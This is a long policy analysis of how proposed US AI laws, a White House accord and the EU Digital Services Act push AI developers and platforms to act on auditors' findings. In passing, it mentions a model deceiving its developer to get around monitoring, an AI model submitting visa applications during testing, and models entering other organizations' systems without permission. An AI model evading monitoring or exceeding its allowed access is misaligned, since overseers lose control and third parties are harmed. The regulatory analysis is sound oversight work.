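The framework already makes some recommendations binding. If the developer had promised in its framework to filter all versions of its model, leaving the filter off would violate section 4(a) regardless of the IVO's opinion, and a court could order the company to comply. The developer could try to avoid this by deleting the promise. Unlike in Illinois, an IVO would then assess the weakened framework, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements might not allow the deletion.

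The Under Secretary may order any number of ad hoc assessments, at any time, to check whether a developer has implemented a recommendation. These assessments cost money and take up senior staff's time, so a company might fix a minor problem to avoid them. In the earlier example of the missing filter, the fix costs $40 million and the expected loss of business without it is $10 million. The developer would therefore add the filter only if it expected the assessments to cost it at least about $30 million, including staff time.

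The IVO may also refer violations of section 5 to the Attorney General and to states that have opted in, but this is of little help against a refusal if refusing isn't a violation.

Section 8, by contrast, gives the Secretary of Commerce power to stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. That order lasts at most 45 days, and possibly less if the developer asks for a hearing. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

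The Secretary may base the restrictions in these orders on whether particular safeguards are present, so she could forbid the business version to operate without the virus filter. The order must also describe any corrective action that could end the danger. It takes effect at once, and suing does not automatically suspend it. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years. In practice, this is a corrective order, and few developers would defy it.

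Unless the danger is too urgent, the Secretary must offer a developer notice and "an opportunity to cure" before issuing a provisional order. The developer in the example could refuse the filter in March and again in September, then avoid the order by installing it after the Secretary gave notice. The threat of an order therefore gives the developer a reason to prepare the fix but not to make it early.

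### Between inadequate and imminent

The bill therefore responds strongly to imminent risk but weakly to inadequate safeguards. An IVO may find safeguards inadequate when the Secretary has no grounds to find that a catastrophe is imminent. Many serious findings would probably be of this kind. For example, the missing filter makes it easier for someone to build a dangerous virus, but that person would still need a laboratory, materials and months of work, and nobody may be trying yet.

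If the IVO learned in May that a business customer was already using the model to design such a virus, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, who could act immediately. The filter and the recommendation would be the same as in March, but in March the developer could have fixed the problem before anyone was in danger.

The width of this range depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. On a literal reading, a material risk that exists today is "present" even if the disaster is years away, so the Secretary could act on the March report. But the 72-hour referral would then apply to nearly every serious deficiency, even though the bill requires imminence in addition to inadequacy. A court might well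 prefer the narrower reading. The Secretary is never obliged to issue an order, and one who didn't want a fight with a large company could say that the risk was not imminent.

Section 8 is also the only way the federal government may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans. It also means that a broad reading of "imminent" would expand the Secretary's power and equally limit the president and every other agency.

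*Congress moves at tech pace*, a broadly favourable analysis, says the problem is that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". It notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report involve no harm. One of these is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The Under Secretary would hear of this within 72 hours and could order a new assessment. But the government could make the developer change the model only if the developer had broken a promise in its framework or a catastrophic risk was imminent.

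### What the daily penalty is worth

The maximum penalty under section 5 is $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year for one violation. The top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. For a company at that threshold, a full year's penalty would be substantial, at about 11% of its annual AI spending. For a company that spends $50 billion a year, it would be about 0.7%.

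If refusing a recommendation counted as a violation, even a modest chance of a penalty could change the company's decision about the filter. Suppose the company sees a 10% chance of a full year's penalty. That adds $36.5 million to the right-hand side of the condition in the first section, which already includes the $10 million of business the company expects to lose. The total of $46.5 million is more than the $40 million cost of the fix, so the company installs the filter.

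Under the more natural reading, that penalty adds nothing, and the company leaves the filter off unless publicity convinces it that the chance of losing the $100 million of business has risen from 10% to above 40%. Publishing an expert's finding that the model's risks outweigh its benefits might be enough, since that is far more alarming than anything an Illinois auditor has to write. However, the developer may redact details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which include a virus filter. Officials, but not customers, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad, and she has 30 days to decide.

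### Whom the assessor has to please

An IVO has to keep its licence and its clients. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make that fix.

This exception is sensible, because otherwise an IVO would lose its licence when its client ignored its recommendations. It also encourages candour, because an IVO that called the account monitoring adequate on March 22 to keep its client happy would struggle to blame the developer later. But once the IVO has put the right recommendation in writing, it is fairly safe whether or not the developer acts. It may also have a reason to recommend too much, since a long list of fixes protects it better if something goes wrong.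 A developer can more easily ignore the important recommendation when it is one of forty.

However, the IVO has a commercial incentive to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it and few companies are large enough to need one. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules and may license only organizations that have demonstrated independence from the AI industry. But section 5 itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent in practice and whether there were enough of them. If there were only two or three, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, since doing so could leave some developers without an assessor.

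Lawsuits would add little pressure. A licensed IVO is immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an IVO that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules has not committed willful misconduct.

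The case for immunity is that a small assessor could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so few would enter the market without protection. That is a good argument for capping damages but a weaker one for near-total immunity, under which an IVO that missed an obvious danger through mere carelessness would risk only its licence and reputation.

The developer gets no such immunity, and after a disaster the March 1 report could help victims prove negligence. This risk of liability may be the largest pressure the bill puts on a company that refuses a recommendation, although the bill doesn't mention it. The pressure is strongest for harms the company could survive and pay for.

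### Replacing the state laws

Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits and assessments, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers existing laws, but Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target in its summary. States could still apply general laws, such as consumer protection laws, and regulate AI to protect children.

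The Illinois audit would therefore probably disappear. That would be a small loss, because the federal compliance audit is a better version of it for most large developers. The more serious problem is that no state could experiment with a duty to act on findings. Illinois legislators, for example, could not require companies to follow a recommendation even if auditors had repeated it for three years.

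Developers could also be free of the state duties before the federal ones begin. Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would apply from enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and longer to retain an IVO.

### Supporters and critics

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national, risk-based framework. Its six sponsors were evenly divided between the parties. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the bill after criticizing an earlier draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Rep. Trahan called it the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced. A release from her office quoted Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who praised the seven weeks of work between draft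 and bill, "with gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". The bill does set tight deadlines, and its enforcement provisions are mostly in section 8.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill from Anthropic fell short of the FRONTIER Act.

ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption of state safeguards and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but a false reply to an IVO is not a critical safety incident. An employee who knew that the promised account monitoring did not exist would have no official way under the bill to report it, whereas Illinois gives safety employees more help.

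In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026), an accountant, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, and it gives the IVO access to a developer's records. But it does not specify which decisions the developer must record as it makes them, so an IVO that arrives in March may find no record of why the company left the filter off in December.

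Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, concerns the office that would run the scheme. The bill provides for the Under Secretary's post in its definitions, in a clause that lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint someone to it, but does not set up a staff or authorize a budget. The office may collect fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. Yet within 180 days the Under Secretary must write rules on frameworks, on IVOs and on what counts as a significant change to a model. After that, the Under Secretary must license and supervise the IVOs, review every incident report from a developer, settle disputes over redactions and report to Congress.

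This shortage would matter most when an assessment finds inadequacies but no imminent danger, because any response then depends on an official choosing to press the developer. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review incident reports but not IVO assessments, so an overworked office could lawfully leave the March report unread. The powers are also split among three officials. The Under Secretary receives the reports, only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

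### The November revision

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill on November 19, 2026, and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan is still talking to him. The revised bill keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models, and it does not override stronger state laws. Illinois could therefore keep its audit and add a duty to fix what the auditor finds.

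Hashim and colleagues also describe the revision as less prescriptive than two other frontier AI bills before Congress, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Even without such standards, the law could create a duty to act on findings by letting an official order a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendation. The order would probably have to come from an official, because binding a company to whatever a private assessor recommends might be unconstitutional. But without a federal standard, the developer could argue that the order rested on one assessor's opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

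Congress could attach consequences to refusal with only a few changes to the July text. It could add failure to implement a necessary corrective action to the violations listed in section 5(p), and let the developer contest the recommendation first. It could also let the Under Secretary issue a corrective order whenever an IVO calls a developer's response inadequate, even if there is no imminent danger. In the example, she could then have ordered the filter installed on April 1.

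## The White House auditor deadline and the rival federal proposals

Six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before Illinois begins to require audits. No statute backs this promise. In Congress, two newer bills and a draft from Anthropic offer alternatives to the FRONTIER Act, and they differ a good deal in who could make a developer fix a problem.

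### The accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is about "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to establish:

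- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company remediates the problems it identifies;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company remediates problems.

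Officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for the controls, Stan reported. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. It also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

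On paper, the accord goes further than Illinois or the July FRONTIER Act in one respect: the companies have agreed to fix what their auditors find. If an auditor discovered the missing virus filter from the earlier example, the board committee would have to have it installed. But the committee belongs to the company that would lose $40 million by installing the filter, and nobody outside the company has a legal right to enforce that commitment.

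The audit itself could be quite limited. The deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The companies write those standards themselves, so a company could simply describe what it already does. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" might cover a firm that only runs tests on a model. The reported commitments set no minimum depth, so even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe might count, though it would probably miss the unfiltered business version. The commitments also set no date for finishing the audit, as Stan notes, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

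The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they settled on a common standard, a company would find it harder to lower its own unnoticed.

### Who sees the audit, and what happens to a company that ignores it

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. None of the commitments with deadlines involves publishing the report or sending it to the government. The public does not know who the auditors will be, what access they will have or whether officials will see their findings. It also does not know what the White House would do about a company that missed the deadline or did not fix a serious problem.

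The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that hired no auditor would therefore probably not break the law, though it would break a promise to the president. The text leaves open the possibility that the four steps could become law later.

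The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House task force that agreed the dates with the companies, has no clear authority of its own either. Trump announced it on October 4, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported the next day that he had not specified its powers. The task force adopted a charter on October 15. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), that began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027, when the auditors may barely have started. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, but it did commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, including a part on "model control and accountability".

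The SI Force has nonetheless demanded repairs. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the SI Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not name a penalty. This is the closest thing to a general federal instruction to fix AI safety problems, but it covers only rogue behaviour, which does not include a missing filter that no one has yet exploited.

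### Pressure without a statute

A company might still do what the SI Force wants, because the group's members have considerable power in their other jobs. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring cases against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised its commitment to an outside audit but never hired an auditor could conceivably face such a case, although the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Another vice chair, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the defence department, a potential customer for all six companies.

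The earlier condition for fixing a finding gives a rough idea of how strong this pressure would have to be. The filter costs $40 million, and without it the company expects to lose $10 million of business. Suppose the company also has $600 million of government contracts. It would install the filter if it thought refusing carried more than a 5% chance of losing all of them. A company could believe that without an explicit threat from an official.

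However, officials have to know about the filter first, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell them. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other issues. That may reveal some problems, but a company could reasonably decide that an auditor's finding is not an incident. Informal pressure also depends on what officials care about at the time. They may make a company that has recently quarrelled with the White House fix everything and leave a favoured company alone.

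### How models reach the market now

The White House's *EO 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, already gives the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered" model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Those partners get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

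Government testers with 30 days of access to a model might well find a dangerous capability, and the developer might well fix it, but their right to examine the model does not let them forbid its release. An executive order also can't create the power to block a private company's release by itself, since the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to bind private companies.

In practice, the government may have more control than this. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. That suggests developers already treat the government's agreement as necessary. Hashim and colleagues do not explain what criteria officials use, or cite a case in which an auditor's finding delayed a release.

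Early access could give an audit finding some force if the timing were right. If the auditor reported the missing filter to the board while officials were testing the model, and the company told the officials, they could ask for the filter before the release. Few companies would want to begin by refusing. But in the example, the filter is missing from a version already on sale, so early access has ended. Officials would have to rely on the next release or some other form of pressure.

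The current arrangements may sometimes get developers to fix what auditors find, which no audit statute does, but nobody can count on that. A developer cannot look up what it has to fix, and an auditor cannot tell a reluctant client that the law requires a repair. This administration or the next could drop the practice at any time.

### Three designs for a federal law

The bills would replace some of this discretion with written powers. All of them would work through the Commerce Department.

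| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Independent verification organizations assess; the government approves | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Against what standard | Apparently binding federal standards | Binding federal standards | None that the government may set |
| Who can order a fix short of a halt | The regulator, in effect, by withholding approval | CAISI, the department's AI centre, at least for growth limits and human oversight | Nobody, under the reported provisions |
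| How soon the power starts | No start date reported | Emergency halts almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | No start date reported; each block needs a court order |

Like the November version of the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would not override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

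The proposals have little time left in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't become law by then. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Senator Adam Schiff, the California Democrat sponsoring the MONITOR Act, but Trump can still veto any bill that passes.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Under Schiff's bill, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Independent verification organizations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues describe only the FRONTIER Act as lacking binding federal safety standards, which implies that the MONITOR Act has them.

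Requiring approval before sale changes the developer's choice more than a fine would. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that refused to install the filter could go on selling the business version and keep the $40 million. If the company needed approval first, and the regulator would not approve the version without a filter, refusing would save it nothing. It could not sell that version until it installed the filter, and it would lose more sales each week it argued. The company would probably install the filter before applying.

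The power to withhold approval can therefore work as a corrective order even if the bill never mentions one, because the regulator can tell the developer what is missing. But it works best on a model that is not yet on the market. If the auditor found the gap after the regulator had approved the model, the regulator would need to be able to suspend the approval or attach new conditions to it. Suspending a widely used model over one missing filter would also harm many customers who have nothing to do with viruses, so a regulator might well decide against it. A separate power to order the filter installed by a certain date would be easier to use, but Hashim and colleagues do not mention one in the MONITOR Act.

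If each of five developers released a major model every 110 days, the interval mentioned earlier, the regulator would also have about 17 approvals to decide each year, not counting smaller updates. Developers would press it to decide quickly. Requiring approval makes it more important that assessors are independent, because an unfavourable report could delay a client's launch. Assessors would know this, and a client that chooses and pays its assessor, as under the FRONTIER Act, would have more reason to look for a lenient one.

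### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the company

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy sponsor the SAFE AI Act. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. The sponsors announced an outline on November 19 in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and later released a discussion draft.

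The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to the public or to their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

Government evaluators do not depend on the developer for fees, so the company can't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. But they may be less independent of politicians. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, which the administration now calls CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An evaluator whose superiors wanted a company punished or protected might feel pressure to write a finding that suited them.

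Binding standards would require many of the fixes that the FRONTIER Act leaves voluntary. If a standard required filters on every version of a model, the missing filter would violate it as soon as it took effect, whether or not an evaluator had recommended installing one. If the standard covered only public chatbots, the evaluator would have to rely on the Secretary's power to block, a drastic response to one gap. The standards would therefore have to be fairly detailed to be useful, and whoever wrote them would have to keep revising them as the models changed.

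The draft does include some powers short of a halt. CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models, and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These restrictions are far more expensive than a filter, and no private auditor could impose anything like them.

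Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The most likely cases are probably like the four Anthropic has reported, in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. The owner of such a system might be able to sue, which gives a developer a reason to act on an auditor's warning about weak containment. Liability would give a developer less reason to act on a warning about the virus filter. When a customer asks for dangerous instructions and the model provides them, the developer can argue that the model did what the customer intended and that the customer caused the harm.

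The draft's main weakness is timing. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for a company to release about five major models. Until then, the government would again be able to respond strongly to an emergency but only weakly to an inadequate safeguard.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

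On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would not need a licence. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If an evaluator called the missing filter a serious deficiency, the developer could next time hire one that did not consider it serious.

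To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and, according to The Next Web, show an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. An evaluator's report would therefore carry little special weight even in the one proceeding that could stop the model. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order first, and the developer can challenge it afterwards.

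Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that evaluators without licences or standards will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This seems mostly right, since a developer that doesn't intend to act on an audit's findings has no reason to pay for a thorough one. A few developers might choose a demanding evaluator to impress customers, but those developers need the law least.

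Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects to how the court would weigh a request to block a model. The court must consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A defender could reply that the judge would already know about that harm, because the department must first have proved a catastrophic risk. Still, a judge may give extra weight to the harms that the draft lists, and it could easily have listed both kinds.

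Calvin's other objection is harder to answer. The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He thinks it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, adds that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

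There is a reasonable case for requiring a court order, because an official who can suspend a model without a judge's approval can use that power to punish a company. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a judge could protect developers from that while still giving weight to an independent evaluator's findings. The court could also have the power to order a specific repair, which would intrude less than blocking the model and be easier to justify on the evidence. Fear of arbitrary officials also doesn't explain why the evaluators need no qualifications.

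Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. The draft has good provisions on AI companies' security, and it addresses failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

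## Technology audit laws in force in the European Union and New York City

Two technology audit laws have been in force long enough to show how companies respond to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to adopt their auditors' recommendations or justify refusing them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but not to change anything if an audit reveals bias. Neither law targets frontier developers, whose models come under a separate European law, the AI Act.

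### Adopt the recommendation or justify refusing it

The DSA's audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the DSA's rules, including those on illegal content, advertising and the protection of minors. The auditor also checks whether the company has met its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

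For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or the auditor declines to conclude. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that receives an overall opinion other than positive must "take due account" of the auditor's recommendations and adopt an implementation report within one month. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the report must set out the measures the platform will take, its reasons for refusing any recommendation, and any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance.

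This duty is stronger than the one in the July FRONTIER Act, which requires a developer to describe its response but not to give reasons. Platforms also publish their implementation reports, so outsiders can judge the reasons. But Article 37 does not require anyone to approve them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and the practical risk of refusing a recommendation is that the Commission will find the platform in breach of the underlying rule.

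The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the auditor also may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The ten-year limit prevents an auditor from staying too long, but none of these rules prevents a platform from dismissing an auditor after a single critical report.

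### What happened to X's negative findings

X, formerly Twitter, replaced its auditor after a critical report. In its *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI Consulting reached a negative conclusion on Article 34(2), which lists what a platform must consider when it assesses systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly examined its recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. It also found that X had not assessed the risks of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could also create risks. FTI recommended full risk assessments of each recommender system and of the policy.

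A month later, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) refused, noting that the Commission was already investigating X's compliance with this article and might interpret it differently from FTI. X said it would wait for the Commission's decision. Under alternative measures, X wrote "Not applicable". It gave the same reason, in nearly identical words, for refusing recommendations on reducing systemic risks and on its public database of advertisements.

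X then hired BDO, whose *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO formed no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including Article 34(2), because it did not have the documents behind the Commission's case. X therefore had no recommendation about risk assessment to accept or refuse in its second implementation report (X, 2025). Nobody had established that X had fixed the problem or that FTI had been wrong about it.

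| DSA duty | FTI, August 2024 | X's reply, September 2024 | BDO, September 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, Art. 15(1) | Negative | Agreed to add missing information | No criticism listed | – |
| Protection of minors, Art. 28(1) | Negative | Refused | No criticism listed | – |
| Risk assessment, Art. 34(2) | Negative | Refused | No opinion | Still investigating |
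| Risk reduction, Art. 35(1) | Negative | Refused | No opinion | Still investigating |
| Advertising database, Art. 39(1) | Positive with comments | Refused | No opinion | Breach |

X accepted some recommendations, mostly ones that were easy to carry out. It repaired a contact page that had sent some users to the wrong form, promised to report the grounds on which users complain, and agreed to record board discussions of risk reviews. The comply-or-explain rule probably helped, since justifying a broken contact page would have taken more work than fixing it.

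X did give reasons that a reader can assess for refusing FTI's recommendation on protecting minors. FTI wanted strong age checks because X generally accepted whatever age users entered. X replied that few of its users were minors, that the DSA does not let regulators force it to collect extra personal data to establish age, and that Commission guidance was coming. BDO apparently had no objection the following year, although X's 2025 report does not mention any new age checks. The Commission's guidance, published in July 2025 after BDO's audit period had ended, treats self-declared age as insufficient, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

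### Auditors who decline to judge

BDO was following the policy of its industry group, the European Contact Group, to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the group advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. In that round, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations.

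The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. That is true, but it is a reason for an auditor to state the limits of its evidence. FTI reached conclusions about X while the same investigation was under way. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The policy leaves the audit without an opinion on the duties that the Commission already has reason to worry about. Investigations can last for years, and a platform under investigation can choose an auditor that it knows will give no opinion on those duties.

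Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds, so switching isn't yet a common tactic. Most platforms had little reason to switch, because Albert found that X was the only one of the 19 to receive a negative conclusion on systemic risks in the first round. Other auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented its process, and their recommendations were often vague requests for clearer policies. For example, the DSA requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on risk. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments, without saying whether the platform should have done one for any particular feature.

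### Fewer negative conclusions, but not always more repairs

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% in the 2024 reports to 6% in the 2025 reports, while the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, but its findings are not especially favorable to the platforms. In 2025, 19 of 23 still received a negative overall opinion, mainly because it is easy to fail at least one of several dozen duties.

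Some of the improvement is probably real. There were no negative conclusions on recommender systems, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the provision. But the share of negative conclusions on promptly telling people the outcome of their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG found short-term corrective measures in content moderation but limited evidence that they worked in the long run.

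These percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X therefore improved the average when BDO reached no conclusion on duties where FTI's had been negative. The 2025 figures also include four platforms audited for the first time. The percentages measure what auditors concluded, which is only loosely connected with how many recommendations platforms carried out.

The share of negative conclusions depends on whether partial compliance counts as negative. In Zornetta's table of the first round, auditors marked 39 duties "not compliant" out of about 1,195 on which they reached a view, or 3%. Adding the 93 marked "partly compliant" brings the share to 11%. KPMG's figure is also 11%, so KPMG probably counted partial compliance as negative.

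Auditors also applied different standards. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule requires platforms to let users change how recommendations work.

- YouTube's auditor, EY, reported comparing recommendations before and after it changed the settings.
- EY also audited Facebook and Instagram, but there it described checking only that the option existed and was easy to reach.
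- TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year.

TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while claims without supporting evidence passed. The researchers studied only four audits and could not see the confidential versions, which may contain the missing evidence. Still, a platform could notice this pattern and choose an auditor less likely to admit such limits.

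The auditors also disagreed about age checks. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Facebook and X followed much the same practice, but EY accepted the ages that Facebook's users entered as meeting this standard, while FTI recommended that X improve its checks.

Wikipedia's results changed the most. In 2024 its auditor, Holistic AI, found that it complied with all 77 duties that applied, including a rule on report templates that, as Zornetta points out, was not yet in force. In 2025 Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform. Wikipedia's compliance is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year.

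Part of the trouble is that the DSA sets few precise standards. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclose "platform-defined compliance benchmarks", meaning the platform helped set the standards it was audited against. Guidance such as the guidelines on minors should gradually reduce this problem. The guidelines aren't binding, but Compact expects auditors to use them in the 2025–2026 round.

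### Whether the Commission used the audits

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmark deceived users, that its advertising database was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings on July 12, 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished its audit report, so the audit did not start the case. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) lists the audit among X's arguments about the advertising database. FTI had concluded that X complied with the duty to maintain the database, although searching it was impractical. The Commission addressed X's claim about the audit but still found a breach. Zornetta notes that FTI had also found X compliant on researchers' access to data,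 which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings.

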